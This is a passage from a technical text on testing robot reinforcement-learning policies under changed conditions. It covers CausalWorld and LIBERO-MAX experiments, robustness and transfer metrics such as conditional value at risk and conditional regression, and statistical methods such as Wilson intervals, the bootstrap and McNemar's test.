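The extreme version sets all parameters to extreme values at once, as in CausalWorld's P11. It leaves out mixed cases, where only some parameters are extreme. Mixed cases make up half of all combinations for the pendulum, which has two parameters, and three quarters for the walking robots, which have three.

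Packer and colleagues trained agents on each version and tested them on each version, which gives nine pairings. They measured the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached a set goal, such as walking 20 metres, because the reward itself can change with the parameters: a heavier robot uses more energy and loses reward even if it walks just as far. Three numbers then summarise each algorithm. *Default* is the success rate when both training and testing use the fixed version, and *interpolation* is the rate when both use the random version. *Extrapolation* is the geometric mean

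$$\sqrt[3]{s_{FR}\; s_{FE}\; s_{RE}},$$

where $s_{FR}$ is the success rate after training on the fixed version and testing on the random one, and E stands for extreme.

They tested two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and PPO, and two methods designed for generalisation, EPOpt and RL². EPOpt runs a batch of episodes under varied conditions and, after an initial phase, learns only from the worst tenth. RL² uses a recurrent network, which has memory, and keeps the conditions the same for two episodes in a row so that the agent can use what it found out in the first. Both need an underlying algorithm, so the researchers combined each with A2C and PPO. The table shows average success rates over the six tasks and five runs. The results for methods other than RL² are for networks without memory.

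| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| RL² with A2C | 46% | 46% | 34% |
| RL² with PPO | 22% | 30% | 21% |

Packer and colleagues mainly found that the standard algorithms generalised better than the specialised ones, and that training on varied conditions was enough for fairly good interpolation. EPOpt with PPO is a clear exception, as it beat plain PPO on all three measures and had the best interpolation score of all, though A2C extrapolated slightly better. Its advantage came from the three tasks in which actions are continuous quantities such as forces. In the other three, where the agent picks from a short list of actions, it generalised worse than PPO.

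The poor results for RL² are weak evidence against adapting to new conditions. RL² often failed to learn even the fixed version within the 15,000 training episodes, so it had no working skill to adapt. The extrapolation score also puts methods like EPOpt and RL² at a disadvantage, because two of its three components come from agents trained on the fixed version, which gave them no varied conditions to learn from.

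Scores differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. A2C without memory balanced the pole in every interpolation test and scored 94% in extrapolation. On Hopper, a one-legged walking robot, PPO's score fell from 86% in the default test to 40% in interpolation and 10% in extrapolation.

### What it costs to test every combination

CausalWorld's protocols name five variables: block pose, goal pose, mass, size and friction. With two ranges each, there are

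$$2^5 = 32$$

combinations, or test cells. At 200 episodes per cell, testing one policy on all of them takes 6,400 episodes instead of the 2,400 for the twelve protocols. For each task, Ahmed and colleagues trained 45 policies (three algorithms, three curricula and five seeds), so the total would be 288,000 episodes per task. Adding the default value as a third setting for each variable gives $3^5 = 243$ cells and 48,600 episodes per policy. Each further variable doubles the number of cells if it has two settings and triples it if it has three.

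The researcher could instead keep the budget at 2,400 episodes and run only 75 in each of the 32 cells. If the true success rate in a cell is 50%, the margin of error is then about 11 percentage points, compared with 7 for 200 episodes. With a margin that wide, the researcher could conclude little about individual cells.

But this design measures the average effect of each variable quite precisely, because every episode counts towards all five comparisons. For mass, the researcher compares the 1,200 episodes with range A masses to the 1,200 with range B masses, which gives a margin of about 4 points on the difference. Dividing the same 2,400 episodes between one default test and five single-variable tests leaves 400 for each, with a margin of about 7 points. Testing all combinations also reveals interactions between pairs of variables, with 600 episodes for each of the four combinations of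 a pair's ranges.

An average effect, however, depends on the other conditions in the test. If a policy fails whenever the goal is in range B, it scores 0 in half the cells whatever the mass, so the measured effect of mass is half what it would be with familiar goals. A sensible order is therefore to test each variable alone first, drop those that cause complete failure, and cross the rest.

Two ranges per variable also give only a rough idea of how performance falls with distance. *LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve policies that had learned household tasks for a humanoid robot from demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. Success generally fell as the visual disturbance increased, but the ranking of the policies could change with its strength, so the best policy at one strength may not be the best at another.

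### Changes before and during an episode

CausalWorld's twelve protocols change variables only at the start of an episode. This tests whether a policy can do the task when the new conditions hold from the first observation. If the variables change mid-episode, the policy has to continue from a state it reached under the old conditions, and anything it has inferred about those conditions may now be wrong.

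The earlier example of 100 pushes on a frictionless floor illustrates the difference. The right force equals the block's mass, and the loss is the squared error. Suppose one policy measures the mass after its first push and uses that measurement for the rest of the episode, while another measures it again after every push. Both start with a force of 2. If the mass is 1 or 3 throughout the episode, each policy has a loss of 1 on the first push and 0 on the rest. The two policies therefore score the same in tests that change the mass only at reset.

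Suppose the mass changes from 1 to 3 after 50 pushes. The policy that measured once keeps pushing with a force of 1 and loses 4 on each of the remaining 50 pushes, for a total loss of 201. The policy that keeps measuring makes one bad push, adjusts its force and ends with a total loss of 5.

A mid-episode change can be easier to handle than the same change at the start. If the camera moves when the gripper is already next to the object, the policy has to complete only the last part of the task from the unfamiliar view. But information the policy gathered before the change may be outdated, so which test is harder depends on the task and on when the change happens.

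### LIBERO-MAX: the same episode with and without an event

Measuring the effect of a mid-episode change is difficult because two runs of the same task can drift apart before the change happens. If the robot fails in the run with the change, it may already have been in a worse position by then. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, solve this problem with pairs of runs:

1. The policy attempts a task without any added event, and the program records its actions.
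2. The simulator returns to the same initial state and replays the recorded actions until the gripper first comes within 18 centimetres of a chosen object.
3. The program then changes the scene once, and the policy carries on in the altered scene until the episode ends.

The benchmark has 8,000 such pairs, 1,000 for each of eight types of event, which makes 16,000 runs per policy. The changes last until the end of the episode. Zhang and colleagues tested fourteen pretrained robot policies, and all of them succeeded less often with the event than without it. Their overall success rates fell by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The table gives the smallest and largest drop among the policies for each group of events.

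| Group | Events | Loss in success rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | The target object moves; the place where it should go moves | 21.2 to 52.4 |
| Observation | The camera shifts; noise and a blocked patch appear in the images | 13.3 to 49.7 |
| Appearance and clutter | The lighting changes; the colours change; five irrelevant objects appear | 1.2 to 16.2 |
| Path | An obstacle appears near the target | 1.8 to 8.3 |

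Moving the target object was the most damaging event for eleven of the fourteen policies. This makes sense because the robot is already reaching for the old position and has to change its plan, whereas a change of lighting leaves the plan valid. However, some policies had a particular weakness. For example, image noise reduced Fast-WAM's success rate from 43.4% to 0.3%.

The pairing rules out several other explanations for these losses. Both runs have the same task, instruction, starting state and random seed for the policy, and their actions before the event are identical, so an unlucky start or an early mistake affects both equally. The comparison is limited to one policy, though. Policies approach the object differently, so two of them can be in quite different positions when the event occurs.

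Pairing also doesn't establish that the task was still possible after the event. The researchers ran automatic checks on each altered scene, such as whether objects rested on a surface and stayed within the workspace, but these checks don't prove that a robot could finish the task. A human review of feasibility was incomplete, so some of the loss may come from tasks that no policy could have completed. Between about 3% and 12% of the cases never reached the event or ended before the policy received a new observation. These cases still count in the success rates, and those without an event tend to reduce the measured loss.

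Zhang and colleagues took 2,400 of their cases from LIBERO-PRO, which changes LIBERO's scenes at reset, and 5,600 from a similar benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, so even the runs without an event aren't tests under nominal conditions. The losses come on top of any damage from those changes. A model's success rate without an event also affects its ranking by loss. SmolVLA had the smallest loss, 11.0 points, but it succeeded in only 26.1% of the runs without an event, so its success rate couldn't fall far. MolmoAct2 lost 13.4 points and still had the highest success rate after an event, at 66.9%.

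*LIBERO-MAX* tests fourteen released robot policies, not reinforcement learning as a method. Eight are vision-language-action models, five are world-action models, which also predict how the scene will develop, and one is a hybrid. Models of these kinds learn mainly from recorded demonstrations. The researchers ran each policy with its developers' released settings, so the policies differ in size, training data and the number of actions they carry out between observations. The results can't show which of these differences made a policy more robust, and they don't show whether training by reinforcement learning would have reduced the losses.

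A full test requires many runs, so the researchers also selected a fixed subset of 800 pairs without looking at any policy's results. Across all fourteen policies, the success rates and losses on this subset were within 2.4 points of those on the full set, and 88 of the 91 pairwise policy rankings after an event were the same. A tenth of the full set is enough to compare policies overall, but it leaves only 100 pairs for each type of event.

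### The same camera shift at reset and in mid-episode

To test the effect of timing, Zhang and colleagues also ran three of the policies on the 1,000 camera cases under three conditions: with the original camera, with the camera shifted before the policy's first observation, and with the same shift made mid-episode.

| Policy | Original camera | Shifted from the start | Shifted in mid-episode |
|---|---|---|---|
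| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

All three policies did better when the camera shift came later. For X-VLA, this is often because it can't find its way to the object from the new view. In 106 cases, it succeeded with the original camera and with the late shift but failed when the shift came at the start. In 74 of these, the gripper never got within 18 centimetres of the object. HiMem-WAM had 59 such cases, and in all but two the gripper got that close before the policy failed.

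X-VLA also did better with a late shift when the shift was a quarter as large. It succeeded in 36.0% of cases when the shift came at the start and 51.7% when it came in mid-episode. So the advantage of a late shift wasn't just a result of X-VLA's almost complete failure when the larger shift came at the start.

But a mid-episode test can reveal failures that a reset test misses, because a policy that can do the task from either camera view may still fail when the view switches. In 84 cases across the three policies, the policy succeeded with the original camera and with the shift at the start, but failed when the same shift came mid-episode.

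Such failures may occur because many of these policies plan several actions at a time and carry them out before observing the scene again. After an event, the robot may still execute actions planned for the old scene. In 13 of the 84 cases, however, the robot executed no leftover actions, so they can't be the only cause.

The researchers therefore varied the number of actions between observations, from 2 to 16, for four policies on the 800-pair subset. In all 18 settings, the success rate was between 11.1 and 23.0 points lower with an event than without one. More frequent observations didn't reliably raise the success rate. X-VLA succeeded in 10.8% of the runs with an event when it received an observation after every 2 actions, and in 39.2% when it received one after every 16. The drop caused by the event was also larger at 16 actions, because the success rate without an event had risen even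 more.

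## Metrics: turning test runs into a measure of robustness or transfer

When X-VLA received observations less often, it succeeded more often after a mid-episode event, but the event also reduced its success rate by more. Whether this made it more robust depends on the metric. Researchers calculate a robustness metric by scoring each episode, comparing scores between conditions and often combining many conditions into one number. The choices made at any of these steps can change which policy ranks higher.

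### Scoring one condition

The *success rate* is the share of episodes in which the policy completes the task, $\hat p = k/n$ for $k$ successes in $n$ episodes. It is the usual measure for robot manipulation, but it doesn't measure partial progress. As Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Success*, a policy that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of 0.

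CausalWorld's protocols instead average the fractional success $F_i(H)$ at the last step $H$ of each episode $i$. Over $N$ episodes, the score is

$$\bar F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(H).$$

Fractional success and success rate can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy ends every episode with 85% of the goal filled, while another fills all of it in half of its episodes and 60% in the rest. The first policy has the higher average fractional success, at 0.85 compared with 0.80. But if success means filling more than 90% of the goal, its success rate is 0%, compared with 50% for the second.

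Scoring only the last step also leaves out how the block reached its final position. A policy that takes two seconds to move the block to the goal scores the same as one that takes nine, and a policy that pushes the block through the goal and out the other side scores 0.

The definition of the overlap score can also vary. CausalWorld divides the overlap between block and goal by the goal's volume. In *Exploring CausalWorld*, Wang and Jin (2024) trained agents to push blocks with a reward that instead divides the overlap by the total volume of block and goal, counting the shared part once. If half of a block lies inside a goal of the same size, CausalWorld's score is 0.5 and Wang and Jin's is 0.33.

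Tasks such as walking have no natural score between 0 and 1, so researchers rescale the return. *RobustRLlib* uses the *normalised return*

$$S = 100\,\frac{\bar R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

where $\bar R$ is the average return and $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are fixed reference values for the task. For Hopper, the one-legged walking robot, these are −20.27 for random actions and 3,234.3 for an expert policy, so a return of 1,607 gives a score of 50.

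The upper reference value means different things in different tasks. For Hopper it is an expert's return, for a car-racing task the return at which the task counts as solved, and for Pusher the return of an ordinary trained policy under nominal conditions. A score of 80 can therefore be a much greater achievement in one task than in another, but an average over tasks treats the two scores as equal. The reference values also stay the same when conditions change, so if the task gets harder, the score falls even for the best possible policy. The library reports safety as a separate score.

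### Comparing familiar and unfamiliar conditions

Let $J_{\text{in}}$ be a policy's score in-distribution and $J_{\text{out}}$ its score out-of-distribution. Three common comparisons are

$$\text{generalisation gap} = J_{\text{in}} - J_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{J_{\text{out}} - J_{\text{in}}}{J_{\text{in}}}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{J_{\text{out}}}{J_{\text{in}}}.$$

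*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports both the relative drop and the retention when comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. Retention is 1 plus the relative drop, so the two numbers carry the same information. If $J_{\text{in}}$ is the score under nominal conditions, the ratio is the retention of nominal performance.

A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 and a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 are both drops of 0.2, but the relative drops are 25% and 50%.

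Ratios of scores are meaningful only if a score of zero means "no achievement". Returns in Pusher are negative, and the reference policy has a nominal return of about −24. If the return worsens to −40, the relative change is +67%, which looks like an improvement. If returns are normalised so that random actions score 0 and the reference policy scores 100, the same fall is from 100 to 87, a retention of 87%. That figure depends on which return is set to zero.

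None of these comparisons measures how good the policy is. A policy that never moves has a success rate of 0 everywhere, so its gap is 0 and its relative drop is undefined because the denominator is 0. When the in-distribution score is very low, a few lucky episodes can also produce a huge relative drop or gain. Reporting $J_{\text{in}}$ and $J_{\text{out}}$ themselves is safer, and readers can calculate the gap and relative drop from them.

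### Why SmolVLA's small loss is misleading

*LIBERO-MAX* runs each case with and without a mid-episode event, so each policy's 8,000 pairs fall into four groups. Zhang and colleagues give these counts for the policy with the highest success rate after an event and the policy with the smallest loss:

| | MolmoAct2 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both runs | 5,091 | 916 |
| Success only without the event | 1,336 | 1,170 |
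| Success only with the event | 264 | 287 |
| Failure in both runs | 1,309 | 5,627 |

Without the event, MolmoAct2 succeeded in 5,091 + 1,336 = 6,427 cases (80.3%) and SmolVLA in only 916 + 1,170 = 2,086 (26.1%). Yet SmolVLA looks more robust when measured by the gap, since it lost 11.0 points and MolmoAct2 lost 13.4.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculate the *conditional regression*, the share of cases solved without the event that the policy fails with it:

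$$\text{MolmoAct2: } \frac{1{,}336}{6{,}427} = 20.8\%, \qquad \text{SmolVLA: } \frac{1{,}170}{2{,}086} = 56.1\%.$$

Of the fourteen policies, SmolVLA failed the largest share of the cases it could otherwise solve (more than half), and MolmoAct2 failed the smallest.

Conditional regression counts successes that turn into failures but not failures that turn into successes, so it can be above zero even when a disturbance does no overall damage. Even a harmless disturbance sends the robot along a slightly different path, and if the policy is erratic, this will change some outcomes in both directions. Under the mid-episode camera shift, HiMem-WAM lost 66 successes and gained 67, so its success rate barely changed, but its conditional regression was 9%.

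The relative drop subtracts gains from losses. It is −17% for MolmoAct2 and −42% for SmolVLA, so SmolVLA is still much more fragile, though the gap is smaller than with conditional regression.

### Combining many conditions into one score

Suppose a researcher tests two policies under ten conditions. Policy X succeeds in 90% of episodes in nine conditions and 10% in the other. Policy Y succeeds in 75% of episodes in every condition. Someone who wants the highest average success rate would choose X, but Y is the better choice if no condition is acceptable in which the policy nearly always fails.

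*Conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance, covers the range between these two positions. It is the mean of the worst share $\alpha$ of conditions. With the scores in order from the lowest, $s_{(1)}$, to the highest, $s_{(n)}$, and $k = \alpha n$,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)}.$$

With $k = 1$ it is the worst case, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary mean.

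| Conditions included | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Worst one | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Worst fifth | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Worst half | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Worst six | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| All ten (mean) | 0.82 | 0.75 |

For the worst fifth of conditions, X's score is 0.5, the mean of 0.1 and 0.9. Y leads when the researcher averages the five worst conditions or fewer, and X leads when the average includes six or more. Researchers who report conditional value at risk therefore need to state $\alpha$, and ideally to choose it before seeing the results.

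The mean depends on which conditions the benchmark's designers included. If they add two more versions of the condition in which X fails, X's mean falls from 0.82 to 0.70, below Y's, although neither policy has changed. If that condition made up only 1% of cases in practice, X would average 0.89.

The worst-case success rate doesn't depend on how often each condition occurs, but it is sensitive to chance. Policy Y's true success rate is 75% in all ten conditions, but if the researcher runs only 20 episodes per condition, the lowest observed rate will be about 60% on average. With 200 episodes per condition, it will be about 70%. Testing more conditions also pushes the lowest observed rate down. To compare worst cases fairly, the researcher should test each policy in the same conditions with the same number of episodes, and rerun the apparent worst condition with fresh episodes.

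The ranking also depends on whether "worst" refers to conditions or to episodes. Each episode in these tests scores either 0 or 1. Y fails in 25% of its episodes, so its worst fifth are all failures and average 0. X fails in 18%, so its worst fifth include a few successes and average 0.1. X now beats Y because this calculation doesn't reflect the concentration of X's failures in one condition.

### Measuring transfer

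The metrics so far describe a policy that has stopped learning. Transfer also includes how quickly an agent learns a new task. Wang and Jin list three measures of this, credited to Narvekar and colleagues: jumpstart, time to threshold and asymptotic performance. Let $L(n)$ be the score on the new task after $n$ training steps on it, for an agent that has already learned another task, and $L_0(n)$ the score for an agent with no earlier training.

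- *Jumpstart* is the head start before any training on the new task, $L(0) - L_0(0)$.
- *Time to threshold* is the number of steps until the score reaches a chosen level $\theta$, that is, the smallest $n$ with $L(n) \ge \theta$.
- *Asymptotic performance* is the level at which the curve flattens out. The benefit of transfer is the difference between the final values of $L$ and $L_0$.

The *zero-shot score* is $L(0)$. It differs from jumpstart when an untrained agent has a nonzero score, for example because the block sometimes starts partly inside the goal.

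The invented curves below show the fractional success of three agents learning to stack two blocks. One agent has already learned to push a block, and another has already learned to pick one up.

| Training steps on stacking (millions) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Learned pushing first | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
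| Learned picking first | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The pusher has the better zero-shot score and the larger jumpstart, 0.40 compared with 0.10. It also reaches a threshold of 0.5 first, after one million steps instead of two. But the pusher never reaches a threshold of 0.7, which the picker reaches after three million steps. The picker also has the better asymptotic performance. The pusher ends 0.20 below the agent without earlier training, which is *negative transfer*. Sliding a block into the lower half of the goal brings a quick reward, so the agent may never learn to lift.

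These measures leave out the steps used for the earlier training. If learning to push took four million steps, the pusher needed five million in total to reach 0.5, whereas the agent without earlier training needed three million. Earlier training saves two million steps per new task here, so it reduces the total only if the researcher reuses the pushing policy for more than two such tasks.

Time to threshold is also sensitive to noise, because a score that fluctuates around 0.48 will cross a threshold of 0.5 by chance. Requiring the score to stay above the threshold for several tests in a row reduces the problem.

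Reporting the highest point on a noisy curve causes a similar error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examines this on Atari games. The algorithm CURL appeared to beat another algorithm, DER, but CURL's result used the highest score reached and DER's did not. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its results were far better than CURL's published ones.

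### What seven successes in ten trials can establish

Suppose a robot succeeds in 7 of 10 trials. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval for such results. With $\hat p = 0.7$, $n = 10$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence,

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} = \frac{0.892 \pm 0.343}{1.384},$$

which runs from 0.40 to 0.89. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true success rate. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 0.42 to 0.98 and breaks down at the extremes. For 10 successes in 10 trials it gives an interval of zero width at 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

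*Memory Without Curation* (2026) uses a Bayesian method that first treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates on the results. After $s$ successes in $n$ trials, the success rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $n-s+1$. For 7 successes in 10 trials, the middle 95% of that distribution runs from 0.39 to 0.89, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

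Small samples are common. Snyder and colleagues report that robot manipulation studies usually run 10 to 60 trials, while *Physical AI* calculates that reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy. Simulation makes larger samples practical, but not every benchmark uses them. *RoboLab* (2026) runs 10 episodes per task, warns that this gives a margin of error of about 30 percentage points for a single task, and recommends at least 100 for conclusions about individual tasks.

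### Seeds and episodes

Running more test episodes gives a more precise score for one trained policy, but it doesn't show how much the score would change if the researcher trained the policy again.

Suppose an algorithm trained with five seeds produces policies that succeed in 90%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of 200 episodes each. Counting all 1,000 episodes as independent trials gives a success rate of 70%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 73%. That interval describes only these five policies. To draw a conclusion about the algorithm, the researcher has to treat the five seed averages as the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard error as $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the seeds' scores and $n$ is the number of seeds. In this example, it is $0.255/\sqrt{5} = 0.114$. With Student's t-distribution, which allows for the small sample, the margin is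 2.78 times the standard error, or 32 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 38% to the maximum of 100%.

*RobustRLlib* follows this principle on its robot tasks by averaging the episodes within each seed before calculating the spread. The intervals in *LIBERO-MAX*, by contrast, reflect only variation between test runs, because the benchmark uses one released version of each model. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives another example, The Colosseum, a manipulation benchmark with hundreds of test sets but only one training seed per policy.

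Episodes can also depend on each other. If nobody resets the scene between jobs, a block that falls off the table in one job affects all the later ones. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) therefore recommends either treating the whole run as the unit of analysis or accounting for the dependence between episodes.

The *bootstrap* calculates an interval without assuming a particular distribution. The program draws five scores at random from the five seeds' scores, allowing repeats, and records their mean. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the means. For the five scores above, that range is 48% to 88%.

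The bootstrap interval is much narrower than the t-distribution interval, but that doesn't mean the estimate is more precise, because five scores contain too little information about how bad an unlucky seed can be. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals from only three runs are too narrow. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default, but notes that it generally needs more data and that the t-distribution is an alternative when its assumptions hold.

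### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues studied how misleading results from a few runs can be. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to imitate papers that report three, five or ten. The median score over the games varied so much that it took 50 to 100 runs to estimate it precisely. Even two different sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could give medians that differed by 20%.

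They recommend the *interquartile mean* instead. The researcher pools the scores from all tasks and runs, drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. Take the normalised scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 1.0, 1.1 and 6.0. The ordinary mean is 1.23, mostly because of the single score of 6.0. The interquartile mean is

$$\frac{0.3 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 1.0}{4} = 0.60.$$

The median is 0.55, but it uses only the two middle scores, so it varies more from one set of runs to the next. Agarwal and colleagues calculate an interval for the interquartile mean with a *stratified* bootstrap, which redraws the runs separately within each task so that every task stays in the sample.

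The interquartile mean can, however, be the wrong choice for measuring robustness across conditions. It gives policy X a score of 0.90 and policy Y a score of 0.75, because it drops the lowest quarter of scores, which includes the condition in which X nearly always fails. It suits comparisons of algorithms over many tasks and seeds, where an extreme score may be a fluke. If an extreme score comes from a condition that the robot will meet in use, conditional value at risk is the better measure.

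Agarwal and colleagues also recommend *performance profiles*, which avoid having to choose a single summary number. For every level $\tau$, a profile gives the share of scores above $\tau$. Across the ten conditions, 90% of X's scores and none of Y's are above 0.8, while 90% of X's scores and all of Y's are above 0.7.

### Testing paired results

If the same cases occur with and without a change, as in *LIBERO-MAX*, *McNemar's test* can detect smaller effects than a comparison of two separate success rates. Cases with the same outcome in both runs provide no evidence about the direction of the effect, so the test uses only the $b$ cases that the policy lost and the $c$ cases that it gained. If the change had no effect overall, each of these would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value for $b > c$ is

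$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}.$$

Suppose a policy's success rate falls from 70% to 60% over 100 pairs. If it lost 12 cases and gained 2, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.013, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If it lost 30 and gained 20, the p-value is 0.20. A test that treated the two sets of 100 runs as unrelated would give about 0.14 either way. With five or fewer pairs, McNemar's test can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05, because even five losses and no gains give 0.0625. Six losses and no gains give 0.031.

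MolmoAct2 lost 1,336 cases and gained 264, a split far too uneven to attribute to chance. But with 8,000 pairs, even a trivial effect could be statistically significant, so the size of the loss matters more than the p-value. Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests for this reason and prefer interval estimates of the effect size.

The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. *LIBERO-MAX* derives many cases from the same few tasks, and cases from one task may fail together. Zhang and colleagues therefore also resampled whole tasks in the camera experiment, and the advantage of a late shift over one at the start remained.

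Running many tests raises the risk of a false positive. If two policies are equally good and a researcher compares them on CausalWorld's twelve protocols at the 5% level, the chance that at least one comparison looks significant is $1 - 0.95^{12} = 46\%$ if the tests are independent. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this when they compared policies with each other.

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they look good has the same effect. Snyder and colleagues developed a test that allows repeated checking. Their program starts with an evidence value of 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies this value by $1 + \xi(r_1 - r_0)$, where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the scores of the new and old policy, between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the program sets using only earlier trials. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the value has at most a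 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the researcher checks. If the new policy scores 0.4 higher every time and $\xi$ is 0.5, the value grows by a factor of 1.2 per pair and passes 20 after 17 pairs.

The test accepts success or failure, but also graded scores such as fractional success, which can save many trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case where establishing a difference between policies took 80 trials with success or failure alone but 18 with a continuous score.

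## What the CausalWorld experiments found

In CausalWorld's first results, from 2020, agents learned three of the four tasks tested and failed at the fourth. One of the three ways of training them produced almost no learning. Later experiments with the same tasks or the same robot help explain these failures.

### The 2020 baselines

Ahmed and colleagues trained agents with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms:

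- PPO collects a batch of experience, changes the policy by a limited amount, and then discards the batch.
- SAC stores past experience and reuses it, with a bonus for random actions so that the agent keeps exploring.
- TD3 also reuses stored experience. It trains two estimates of future reward and uses the lower one, because such estimates tend to be too high.

The tasks were Pushing, Picking, Pick and Place, and Stacking2. In the first training regime, every episode began from the same default conditions. In the second, the goal had a new position and orientation in each episode. In the third, every variable took a new value from range A in each episode. Five seeds for each combination of algorithm, task and regime gave 3 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 180 agents, and each agent completed 200 episodes of every test protocol.

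PPO trained for up to 100 million steps, while SAC and TD3 trained for 10 million. At CausalWorld's default rate, 100 million steps amount to 400,000 attempts at pushing a block.

Agents learned all three single-block tasks with enough experience. Picking seems to have taken much longer than pushing, since the PPO videos on the CausalWorld project page go up to 14 million steps for Pushing and 60 million for Picking. No algorithm learned to stack two blocks. Scores stayed below 0.5, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute to agents pushing the lower block into place and leaving the other on the floor.

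These results depend on hand-designed dense rewards. With the sparse reward alone, the researchers saw no success. In Pick and Place, for example, the dense reward includes a target height for lifting the block, so the designers supplied part of the solution.

The reward for stacking may also have contributed to the failure. It has one part for each of the two blocks. In the formula as printed, the second block's part applies only when the distances from the three fingertips to the centre of the first block add up to less than 2 centimetres, which is impossible because the block is at least 5.5 centimetres wide. Either the formula contains a misprint or the agents never received the extra guidance for the second block, so it is worth checking the code before building on the stacking result.

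### Pushing, protocol by protocol

For pushing, Ahmed and colleagues discuss three protocols in detail:

| Test | Trained on default conditions | Trained on random goals | Trained with everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0: default conditions | Good | Good | No useful skill |
| P4: new block poses, range A | Good | Good | No useful skill |
| P5: new goal poses, range A | Poor | Good | No useful skill |

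The agents in the first column were trained with the block always starting in the same place, yet they could handle other starting positions. Ahmed and colleagues think this is because the agents pushed the block to many parts of the floor while exploring during training, and so practised moving it from those places.

The goal never moved in that regime, so the 11 of the agent's 56 inputs that describe the goal had the same values at every training step. The network therefore could not learn how its actions should change with the goal. Training with random goals solved this problem, but P5 draws its goals from the same range as that training. The good score shows that the agents learned to use the goal's position, but it doesn't show how they would handle goals beyond that range.

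He and colleagues later ran all twelve protocols on four kinds of SAC agent, one trained on default conditions and three on random goals. All four scored higher on protocols that use range A than on those that use range B. They also did worse when the block's pose changed, which seems to contradict the 2020 result for P4. Both results can be true if the agents score somewhat lower on new starting poses but still move most blocks to the goal. Besides, P4 is the only protocol that changes the block's pose alone. The other six that change it also change the goal, and four of them use range B.

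P4 and P5 also leave all other variables at their defaults, so an agent that scores well on either could still fail with a heavier block.

### Why randomising everything failed

Under the third regime, agents rarely achieved any significant success, even after 100 million steps. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the agents may have needed more training, or that there may be no single policy that works under all the conditions, since the agents could not observe some of those conditions.

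The second explanation concerns only five of the 14 variables in the benchmark paper's table, the hidden physical ones: gravity, two friction values, and the masses of the block and of the robot's links. Of the other nine, five are colours, which affect neither the physics nor the baseline agents' observations, and four are visible to the agent (the joint positions, the block's size and position, and the goal's size).

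For pushing, one policy could plausibly work for all five. If the robot closes its fingers around the block and moves them slowly, a heavy block follows much the same path as a light one. When the policy's actions set target positions for the joints, the low-level controller also compensates for some of the difference in weight by applying more torque when a joint lags behind its target.

Wang and Jin provide some evidence for this. They trained SAC agents to push blocks weighing between 0.015 and 0.5 kilograms without telling the agents each block's weight. The agents learned, even from scratch. The force needed to slide a block varied by a factor of 33 across those weights, compared with a factor of about nine in range A from mass, floor friction and gravity combined. Hidden differences in sliding force are therefore unlikely to explain a complete failure to learn, although Wang and Jin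 did not vary everything at once.

The best evidence for the first explanation comes from the same robot in a faster simulator. In *Transferring Dexterous Manipulation from GPU Simulation to a Remote Real-World TriFinger*, Allshire, Mittal and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train a policy that picks up a cube and holds it at a given position and orientation. They ran 16,384 simulated robots in parallel on one graphics processor. Training took 1 billion steps (6 hours) without domain randomisation and 4 billion steps (24 hours) with it. Four billion steps is 40 times as many as PPO was given in CausalWorld.

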